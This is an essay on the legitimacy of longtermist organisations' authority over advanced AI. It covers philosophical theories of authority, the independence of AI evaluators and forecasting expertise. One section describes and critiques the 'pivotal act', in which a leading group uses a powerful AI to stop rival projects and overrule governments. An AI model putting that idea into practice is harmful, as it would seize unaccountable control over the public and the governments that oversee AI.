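# The legitimacy of longtermist organisations' authority over advanced AI

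## The organisations and the kinds of authority in dispute

Longtermist organisations prioritise humanity's far future or the prevention of human extinction. Several of them fund, test or build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many have roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement begun around 2009 that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In autumn 2026 this connection became a political dispute in the United States. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collected attacks by senior officials, including a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz* (2026), the movement's donors had helped finance the founding of Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. In October, Anthropic began opening its offices to METR, a nonprofit that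 evaluates AI models and gets some of its funding from the same philanthropic circle. Officials complained that alarmists had too much say over a technology the country needs. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued almost the reverse, that the movement had grown too close to the companies to restrain them.

### From global poverty to the far future

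Effective altruism started as an argument about charity. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement from Singer's argument to two organisations. Two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, set up GiveWell in 2007 to measure how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can for people willing to give away at least a tenth of their income. The typical recommendation was to fund mosquito nets. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) explains that researchers treated a donation like any other decision under uncertainty and estimated what each option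 could be expected to achieve, and nets ranked highest.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; strong versions make it the overriding one. It applies expected-value arithmetic to people who do not yet exist. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that civilisation lasts for 100 trillion years. That gives an expected future of 10 billion years, although the actual future will very probably be much shorter. A one-in-a-million increase in the chance of surviving this century would then be worth 10,000 expected years of civilisation, which is more than any shipment of malaria nets could achieve. But the result depends on the one in 10,000 figure, which nobody can measure. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected future would be a thousand times shorter.

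An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which could happen even if people survive. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) examines, lists engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and authoritarians who use AI to entrench their ideology permanently. MacAskill includes climate change only in an extreme form that ends agriculture. Concern for future people is much older than longtermism. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the magazine that lawyers and economists had worked on fairness between generations since the 1960s, mainly on the environment, and that longtermism had dropped that subject.

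Effective altruists took up AI from a neighbouring group, the online "rationalist" community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and that community had warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity, and their ideas and membership overlapped heavily with effective altruism's. By 2022 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review. The movement also kept funding work on poverty. GiveWell estimated that it had steered over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone. So only part of the movement turned to AI, though some of its institutions turned almost completely. 80,000 Hours began by advising altruists on careers, and nearly everything in its newsletter, *Archive*, for autumn 2026 is about AI.

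A person can now hold the same fears without any longtermist philosophy. According to Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because colleagues there thought AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Anyone who believes that has reason enough to worry for the eight billion people alive today, without any premise about trillions of unborn people. It is therefore harder to tell from an organisation's worries alone whether it is motivated by concern for the far future.

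### What makes an organisation longtermist

A longtermist organisation is one whose stated mission, main funding or leadership gives priority to the far future or to existential risk. Organisations can be longtermist to different degrees, and some meet only one or two of these criteria.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp works. MIRI is older than effective altruism, which borrowed from its early research. "Longtermist" and "effective altruist" mean different things, even when they describe the same people.

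Coefficient Giving is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the mission as helping others as much as possible with the resources available, and mentions neither longtermism nor effective altruism. It does commit the foundation to dividing its money among several "worldviews", and one of the foundation's funds, worth more than $125 million, fights lead poisoning. The foundation began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the charitable foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025); The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself among the beneficiaries. Its mission is therefore at most partly longtermist.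 But it has long been the largest donor to AI safety work, and because that field is small, this funding matters more than the wording of the mission.

METR describes its purpose as finding and publishing evidence about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It is chiefly concerned with losing control of AI systems, which is an existential risk under any usual definition, but its statement of purpose does not mention future generations. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which have no particular tie to longtermism. It also receives support from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which launched a Longtermism Fund in 2022. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them. An older METR page, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists the GiveWell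 and Open Philanthropy co-founder as an unpaid adviser and discloses his marriage to Anthropic's president. METR belongs in the category mainly because of its mission, with some support from its funding.

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that makes forecasts about the next few years and published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It counts as longtermist because of its leadership and what it studies, though its forecasting method does not require longtermist views. The outcomes it forecasts include human extinction, and its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case futures, and then at OpenAI.

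Anthropic is the most contested case. Its corporate purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, sounds longtermist, but many other companies could adopt it. Its early backers included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate and effective altruist whom a court later sentenced to 25 years for fraud. Those stakes are now a small part of the company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the holding Moskovitz and Tuna gave away was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares sit entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, and the listing spreads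 its ownership further. Personal ties have lasted better than financial ones. Karnofsky, once the roommate of chief executive Dario Amodei, works at the company and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls him a key figure in its early days.

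The movement has no membership register that could settle such disagreements. It also has no leader, and Zachary Robinson's Centre for Effective Altruism supports it without directing it. Critics therefore draw the boundary themselves, sometimes very widely. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by a student newspaper, assigns people to the movement based on accounts on its web forum, past employers and political donations. It includes Steven Adler, a founder of the standards group Guidelight, partly because he once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress, and partly because he gave to a political committee that Anthropic's money also reaches. Links this loose could make most people who have worked on AI policy look like members of one campaign. A narrow boundary has the opposite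 fault, since an organisation could avoid being included by changing how it describes itself on its website.

The choice also affects how the evidence reads, because the movement can claim every accurate warning about AI under a wide boundary and disown the bad forecasts under a narrow one. It also affects which research counts as independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI models, and found the same people recurring across their boards and staff. One of them, Guidelight's chief executive Page Hedley, had advised OpenAI, run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the Stanford Review, Coefficient Giving provides most of that institute's money. Since the institute studies how well people predict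 AI, some of the research on longtermists' foresight comes from inside their own network. That justifies looking closely at its methods and data, but not dismissing its results.

### Four kinds of authority

Authority is a claimed right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the power to influence those decisions. The 2026 dispute conflated four things, not all of which meet that definition.

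The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove some of the company's directors. This formal control gives the trustees influence over decisions that employees must carry out and the public must live with.

Delegated oversight is more limited: a company or government allows outsiders to inspect its work and report on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement, in which a METR team will have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. The inspectors' authority comes from the organisation that grants them access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not, in part because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot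 dismiss those supervisors.

Influence on law and policy binds nobody until a legislature or an agency acts. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight and Encode AI helped organise the letter, which Congress was free to ignore. The usual worry about such influence is that money and access give some people a hearing that other citizens do not get, which is a complaint about fairness more than about usurped power.

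Epistemic authority on risk is the least coercive of the four kinds. A source has epistemic authority on a subject when others have good reason to believe its judgement. The AI Futures Project has only this kind, because it has no seat on any company's board and its predicted dates for superhuman AI matter only to the extent that readers accept them. Wide attention does not establish epistemic authority. More than 100 million people may have seen Coxon's resignation post, but the number of views does not show whether readers had good reason to trust him.

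One kind of authority often leads to another. Paul Christiano, whom 80,000 Hours featured in November 2026 for his warnings about AI, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was earlier a senior AI official in the US government. A reputation for good judgement reasonably helps people get such posts, but it isn't enough to justify the authority they hold there. A forecaster needs evidence to be believed, while a director who can stop or release a product that affects everyone has more to answer for, including who appointed them and who can remove them.

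### Being right, being effective and having the right

An exercise of authority is legitimate when something makes it rightful, such as consent, fair procedure, accountability or competence. Legitimacy differs from correctness, which depends on the facts, and from effectiveness, which depends on results. A court that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial has acted legitimately but reached the wrong verdict. An evaluator might publish a correct finding that a model is dangerous, but the finding would be ineffective if the company released the model anyway. If a wealthy donor had a dangerous model withdrawn by privately pressuring a board, the donor would be right and effective, but people could still fairly question the donor's right to intervene.

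Effective altruists' best record is in global health. By GiveWell's estimate, which Singer reports, the $2.6 billion that donors have sent to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This record does not carry over easily to AI. MIT Technology Review observed that accountability is harder for longtermist causes. A charity can count nets and deaths from malaria, but nobody can tell whether a research grant prevented an extinction. The two also differ in consent. Donors who buy nets spend their own money, and a family can decline to hang one up. A decision to slow AI down or press ahead with it affects everyone, including those who would have chosen otherwise. Even within charity, some object to effective altruism's way of choosing for others. Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that gives communities control over the money, told the magazine that it seemed to him very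 "benevolent dictator".

Voters have had one chance to give or refuse their consent directly. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform that stressed pandemics and other disasters. A political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up provided $11 million in support, but Flynn lost the Democratic primary. Winning the general election would have entitled him to vote on federal laws whether or not he was right about pandemics, and his defeat did not show that he was wrong.

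Who should govern the development of AI is a separate question from whether longtermist organisations have special insight into risks that have never yet come about, and both are separate from what their forecasts show. The case for giving these organisations authority tends to start from the forecasts. It holds that they foresaw how AI would develop, so they understand it better than others do, so they should have a larger say in what happens next. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir and an ally of President Trump, attacked the final step in a post quoted by ABC Color. He likened AI safety advocates to a Leninist vanguard, an enlightened few who claim privileged knowledge of where history is going and conclude that they must restrain everyone else for their own good. His objection would stand even if every forecast had come true. Inaccurate forecasts would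 undermine the organisations' claim to insight, but they would not give Sankar's allies, or anyone else, a stronger right to decide.

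## Does knowing more give a right to decide?

Sankar objected in particular to the step from knowing more to having a larger say. Philosophers have argued over that step since Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. Rule by those who know more is now called epistocracy. Few people at longtermist organisations would accept that label, and a team of evaluators inside Anthropic is very different from a philosopher king. But the case for giving such organisations more say over AI shares its main premises with the case for epistocracy, so the objections to epistocracy are a good guide to where the case for these organisations is weak.

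### Obeying someone who knows better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how knowledge could create authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's, and answers that obedience can serve the person who obeys. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out his two main conditions. Under the normal justification thesis, a body has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by weighing those reasons themselves. Under the independence condition, getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse usually fails this condition, so a matchmaker might choose better than most people do and still have no authority over whom anyone marries.

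Authority in this sense is stronger than advice. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members who accept the board's authority follow the ban instead of adding it to their own list of pros and cons, because the board has already considered that list on their behalf. Raz therefore also required that subjects be able to know that the body meets both conditions, since otherwise they obey it haphazardly. Placani doubts that people can often know this. She argues that meeting the conditions at most gives them reason to act as if the authority were legitimate.

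Suppose a group of AI safety researchers could order a halt to the training of more powerful models. The order would bind engineers directly, but it would in effect govern the whole public, because it would change the risks and benefits that everyone gets from AI. Nearly everyone has reason to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and some people also have an illness that better AI might help to cure. Most people would probably care more about somebody getting the answer on survival right than about deciding it themselves. But how fast society should change and what AI should be for are much more like the choice of a spouse, which people want to make for themselves. The researchers' claim to authority is therefore strongest when they confine it to preventing extinction.

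Whether the public can check the researchers is a harder problem. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that following an expert makes up for a person's own poor judgement, so it helps only if that person is better at picking the expert than at judging the matter directly, and by enough to offset the expert's mistakes. Political authority also requires most citizens to settle on the same expert. Patients who don't know medicine can still find a good doctor by looking up where doctors trained and how often patients have sued them. Moral judgement leaves no comparable record, since people can only compare someone else's past moral judgements with their own. The risk of extinction from AI is partly a factual question, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, so people have to rely on researchers' records of predicting nearer and smaller events, which may be a poor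 substitute.

The public also cannot opt out of an authority's decisions about advanced AI. A patient can change doctors and a yacht club member can resign, which limits the damage a bad authority can do. An engineer might escape a national halt on AI development by moving abroad, but the rest of the public could not.

Viehoff's account does allow experts to give binding orders within limits. If a passenger collapses on a plane and a doctor on board cannot give the treatment personally, whoever can should follow the doctor's directions. The duty to save a life already exists, and the doctor only determines how to fulfil it. Similarly, a government's chief scientist may have real authority over how to limit an infection if citizens have already democratically imposed on themselves a duty to limit it. An AI evaluator could have the same kind of authority. If a legislature set the level of risk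 it would tolerate, experts could decide whether a given model exceeded that level, though not what the level should be, and developers would have to accept their finding.

Expertise can also be a reason to appoint someone to an office whose powers come from elsewhere. Congress could staff an AI regulator with safety researchers because they know the subject, but companies would have to obey them because of the law that set up the regulator. If Congress appointed a less able candidate, that candidate would have the power instead of the better one.

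Even passing Raz's tests may not be enough to make an authority legitimate. Raz accepted that other moral considerations sometimes also count, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

### The right to a competent decision

*The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) approaches the question from the side of the people who have to live with a bad decision. It proposes a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made badly by a normally competent one.

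Brennan starts from criminal trials and imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts has any authority, even if the defendant is guilty, because of how the jury decided. Brennan argues that government decisions resemble verdicts because they can ruin lives and nobody can opt out of them. Since voters choose the government, he concludes that incompetent voters wrong everyone else. He would exclude the worst informed, perhaps with an exam like a driving test. He concedes that an exam would also be unjust, because reasonable people would dispute where to set the pass mark, but he thinks it would be the lesser injustice.

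Much of the anger about AI development comes from people who never agreed to a risk of catastrophe and complain that companies are handling it carelessly. Strictly, the competence principle covers decisions backed by force or threats, and AI companies use neither. But Brennan defends the principle partly on the grounds that nobody should expose others to undue risk, and private companies can do that just as governments can.

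Even so, the principle can only disqualify people. Brennan explicitly argues that ignorance is a reason to withhold power, without needing to claim that expertise is a reason to grant it. If a careless laboratory loses its claim to decide, its critics do not inherit that claim, and they face the same standard. A board that stopped a model because of a badly reasoned estimate of extinction risk would fail Brennan's test even if the model was dangerous. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised the field's methods on related grounds, so longtermists cannot assume that they would pass.

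### Estlund's reply

David Estlund grants epistocrats more than most democrats would, agreeing that some political questions have right answers and that some people know more of them. But he denies that anything follows from this about who should rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and only secondarily from the surgeon's skill.

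Most people have never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs some other basis for its authority. He proposes that authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Some views do not qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. A view can qualify and still be mistaken. Even if the pope did have direct knowledge of God's will, it would be wrong to coerce atheists based on Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that he has such knowledge.

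In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies the same reasoning to economists. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates would govern better than everyone else, and that doubt is enough to defeat a claim to rule based on their expertise, whether or not it is correct. Brennan reports Estlund's related worry that people who pass a test of knowledge may also share hidden biases that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

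Both points apply fairly strongly to AI safety researchers. There are far fewer of them than economists, and many share funders, employers and friends. A citizen who distrusts their estimates only has to show that it is reasonable to suspect these ties have distorted the estimates, not prove that they have.

Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, though. He points out that if only fairness counted, a government could settle everything by tossing a coin. A jury's verdict has moral force, even when it is wrong, because trials have some tendency to convict the guilty and everyone with a qualified point of view can see this. On his account, democracy is similarly better than chance, and it is the best at finding good answers among the procedures that everyone with a qualified point of view could accept. Applied to AI, this would make safety researchers expert witnesses who give evidence and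 face cross-examination, while a body that sceptics also accept would reach the verdict.

Critics object to the requirement on several grounds. Viehoff notes doubts about whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's reply blocks only some forms of epistocracy. Brennan objects that Estlund describes what would make democracy fully just but offers little help in choosing between flawed systems. Drawing the line between views is awkward in the case of AI, because some informed people think extinction very likely and others think the idea absurd. If both views qualify, neither side can impose a policy that depends on its own estimate.

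The requirement also favours whoever is already building, because it restrains only people who give orders, and a company training a model gives orders to no one. A reasonable objection therefore blocks the researchers' halt but not the training. On Estlund's account, a legislature can still bind the company without first convincing every sceptic, because the sceptics need only accept the legislature's procedure. His requirement therefore rules out a halt that researchers impose on their own authority but allows one that they persuade Congress to pass.

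### People who cannot vote yet

Longtermists have an argument that none of these philosophers considered. Most of the people whom present decisions affect may not have been born yet, so they cannot vote or buy anything today. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) defines institutional longtermism as the view that, in judging institutions, we should often give significant weight to their expected effects on the far future. It reports an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 100 trillion future people even if humanity never leaves Earth, about 10,000 for each person alive.

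Schmidt and Barrett find that longtermism conflicts more starkly with legitimacy than with justice, equality or freedom. On the common theories, a state is legitimate because the governed consent to it, because it follows a fair democratic procedure, or because all reasonable citizens could accept its laws. Citizens today do not generally consent to longtermist priorities, vote for them or agree with them.

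One longtermist response is that enormous stakes outweigh concerns about procedure. People often accept that procedure must give way when a war or natural disaster threatens many lives, and trillions of lives may be at stake in the far future. The political theorist John Halstead has argued that nearly all major theories of democracy imply that, if the stakes are high enough, society should use whichever procedure produces better results.

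The argument depends on several disputed premises. Some philosophers hold that failing to create happy people harms nobody, in which case extinction is terrible for those who die in it but not for the trillions who never exist. Others object to letting tiny probabilities of vast benefits override everything else. Schmidt and Barrett give the example of choosing between saving 100 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves more lives in expectation, 1,000 rather than 100, but many people think it would be fanatical to take it. Schmidt and Barrett add that institutions are less exposed to this objection than individual donors, because a government has a much better chance of making a difference.

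Even if Halstead is right, longtermists would have to show that giving them more power produces better results, and the evidence on political systems points towards democracy. Schmidt and Barrett cite the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, which found a strong positive correlation with democracy. They also raise the possibility that nobody, including experts, is much good at steering the far future. In that case, a large and varied public may do better than a small group of similar specialists.

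Another response is that democratic principles support the longtermists. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, then excluding future people looks undemocratic. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments do not rule future people, who can repeal any law they dislike. That is a good answer for ordinary legislation, but nobody can reverse an extinction, and a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would not allow its laws to be repealed.

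Future people may well deserve representation, and their claim to it is hardest to dismiss for existential risks. That does not make longtermist organisations their representatives. Future people cannot choose a spokesman, object to what is said in their name, or dismiss anyone who gets it wrong. Small children cannot do these things either, but they have guardians, whom a court can replace for abusing the position. A legislature could similarly appoint and supervise a representative of future generations, but a foundation or company that takes on the role by itself has no such supervisor.

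### Emergencies

The most dramatic argument for exceptional powers is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Banning physics research would only delay the discovery, and banning glass would not remove the glass that already exists. In his optimistic version of this scenario, governments end up with informant networks, constant digital monitoring and executions on the spot.

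Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The Next Web (2019) called Bostrom's four possible remedies "terrifying": restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance.

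Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes, in a passage excerpted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto reason" (one that other considerations may outweigh) for stronger surveillance and policing. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

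The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that in an emergency such as the Covid-19 pandemic, a state may legitimately use powers that would be illegitimate in normal times, and that climate change may be an emergency of that kind. Longtermists could make the same argument about AI. Schmidt and Barrett discuss this extension but doubt that it would persuade many theorists. Most agree that a government can lose legitimacy by behaving badly enough, but few think that it can gain legitimacy just by doing enough good. Schmidt and Barrett also warn that a permanent state of emergency could entrench bad values or a totalitarian government, which longtermists have their own reasons to fear.

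Bostrom would reply that even people very suspicious of surveillance would accept more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. They probably would, but people disagree about whether it is necessary. In a pandemic, the public can see hospitals filling while the government asks for new powers. But for some black balls, Bostrom writes, the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology, so the public would have to accept it on the basis of a forecast.

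The argument is also about states. Emergency powers extend authority that a government already has, and in a functioning democracy a parliament or court can end them. A nonprofit or an AI company has no such authority over the public. If its staff believe an emergency has begun, the argument supports asking the government to act, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

### Acting without settling the future

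Some people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, think that waiting for governments could be fatal. They would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of advanced AI, but none exists, so they think the responsibility falls on whoever is leading AI development when the danger comes. In their view, those leaders should end the immediate danger, if necessary by using a powerful AI system to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one, which the field calls a "pivotal act". The leaders should then leave the large questions about humanity's future to a process that lets values keep developing, and keep their own opinions out of it. The Romans would have done enormous harm if they could have made their morals permanent, and people today might do the same.

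This answers one serious worry, that a small group would impose its own idea of a good future, but it does less to address the power the group would hold in the meantime. Stopping every other AI project would mean overruling governments, some of them nuclear-armed, and the same group would presumably judge when the danger had passed and the handover could begin. Lenin also expected the state to wither away once it had done its work, but the Soviet state held on to its power for decades. Defenders point to the humility and egalitarian outlook of the researchers involved. That description may be accurate, but the public has no way to hold the researchers to it.

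Defenders of a pivotal act can fairly reply that inaction is also a choice. If a catastrophe is about to happen and only one group can stop it, the lack of a mandate would be a poor reason to let everyone die. Nobody expects a passer-by to ask permission before breaking down a door to reach a fire. But the neighbours can see the smoke, the passer-by damages only a door, and their licence to act ends when the fire brigade arrives. A pivotal act would be comparable only if other people could also see the danger, and if the group did no more than was needed and gave up control once somebody with a better claim could take over.

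### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a proposed delay in AI development would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth but lead to 10 million more deaths because new medicines would arrive later. Two groups have to judge the proposal. One puts the risk of extinction without the delay at 5%, and the other puts it at 0.5%. The groups and these numbers are invented, but forecasting tournaments have found real disagreements at least as persistent as this one. With 8 billion people alive, the sums are as follows.

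| | 5% group | 0.5% group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the delay | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Expected lives saved | 40 million | 4 million |
| Lives lost to the delay | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected net result | 30 million saved | 6 million lost |

The groups agree about the value of a life, the effect of the delay and its cost. They reach opposite conclusions only because they started with different estimates of the risk. On these figures, the delay breaks even at a risk of 1.25%, so anyone who puts the risk higher should favour it.

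Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how they are weighted. A simple average of the two is 2.75%, which favours the delay. If nine people in ten belong to the 0.5% group and everyone's estimate counts equally, the average falls to 0.95%, which is too low to favour it. Giving more weight to people with a good forecasting record might change the answer again, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a good record.

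If the 100 trillion future people are also counted, the delay saves 50 billion lives in expectation even on the 0.5% group's estimate, and it would be worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above one in a million. The disagreement over probability then almost stops mattering and is replaced by one over whether to count possible people in this way, which no forecast can resolve. The calculation would also change if the delay allowed a more reckless developer to take the lead.

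If everyone accepted the 5% estimate, the delay would have a large expected benefit. But nothing in the table helps settle whether a company's board, a foundation, Congress or an international body has the right to impose it. Choosing which probability to use and whose lives to count is part of the decision, so whoever makes those choices is already exercising some of the disputed authority.

### Five tests

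The arguments point to five tests for any body that claims a say over advanced AI: consent, accountability, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest, and reversibility. These tests apply to governments and ordinary companies as much as to longtermist organisations.

An arrangement has consent if the people who bear its consequences, or an institution they have authorised, agreed to it. Nobody can ask eight billion people, so in practice the usual test is Estlund's, under which a body must hold its power on a basis that reasonable opponents could accept. Agreement from shareholders or donors does not cover risks to the rest of the public.

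A body is accountable if outsiders can demand its reasons, correct its decisions and remove the people who made them. Claims to act for future generations need especially close scrutiny because the supposed beneficiaries can't do any of these things, so someone alive has to do them on their behalf.

Competence has to relate to the decision at hand. Skill at finding faults in a model is evidence that someone is competent to judge whether the model is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they are competent to decide how much danger a society should accept. Outsiders must also be able to check that competence (following Raz and Viehoff), and a lucky guess does not count as competence (following Brennan).

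Raz's theory also explains why conflicts of interest matter. An authority is supposed to act on the reasons that apply to its subjects, but an organisation that owns shares in an AI developer, or depends on one for money or access, has its own reasons too. An activist group may have them as well if its income or influence grows with public alarm. Disclosing a conflict helps others take it into account, but the conflict remains.

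A company that holds back a model today can usually release it next month, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. This gives some support to caution under uncertainty. However, the power used to enforce caution can also be hard to reverse. A temporary halt might need a surveillance system that no later government is willing to dismantle, even after the halt ends.

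If a group only publishes forecasts, competence and openness about its interests are enough, but a company's board has to pass all five tests.

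## The claim to special insight into risks without precedent

Of the five tests, longtermist organisations have the best case on competence. Yudkowsky's circle was warning about superintelligent machines in the 2000s, and Bostrom published a definition of existential risk in 2002, when scholars had barely begun to study human extinction methodically. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), even Cremer and Kemp, two of the field's sharpest critics, credit the early work with establishing the subject and drawing attention to it.

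Many of these researchers also state their beliefs as probabilities, which lets other people check them. When President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility" in January 2022, he could hardly have been proved wrong. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) contrasts such phrases with the forecasts on Metaculus, a site where Hickman worked. Its users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened.

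The field also has practice in reasoning about rare extremes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the risk of human extinction from natural causes at no more than about 0.05% a century, but the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the next hundred years at one in six. The difference comes almost entirely from technology. Bostrom has pointed out that a calculation of a tiny risk may be wrong. If an analyst calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in disaster, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated figure.

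Some of the movement's funders have also invited people to challenge them. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that Bankman-Fried financed, announced an essay contest on AI risk. In one entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and acknowledged that this was a radical claim in that setting.

All of this shows that longtermists looked at the problem early and carefully. It is weaker evidence that they judge its size correctly, because people who thought the danger negligible had little reason to enter the field. The first researchers also got to define its concepts. Cremer and Kemp report that by May 2021 Bostrom's two main papers defining existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed another way of analysing such risks had 24. Researchers who learned the subject from Bostrom's definitions may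 well agree with him, but that does not independently confirm his views.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when to trust an expert. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, which good feedback makes much easier. Nurses on wards for newborns can sometimes spot a dangerous infection before a blood test does, because the signs are real and the nurses have seen many sick infants. A stock trader with equally long experience deserves less trust, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in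 Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Extinction risk fails the learning condition completely. There are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligent machines to learn from, and a forecaster who wrongly gave extinction a low probability would not live to discover the mistake. It probably fails the regularity condition too. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They concluded that the task was impossible, and asked what anyone could have foreseen about the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Some parts of AI development are more regular, but whether people keep control of the technology also depends on governments,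 rivalries and individual decisions.

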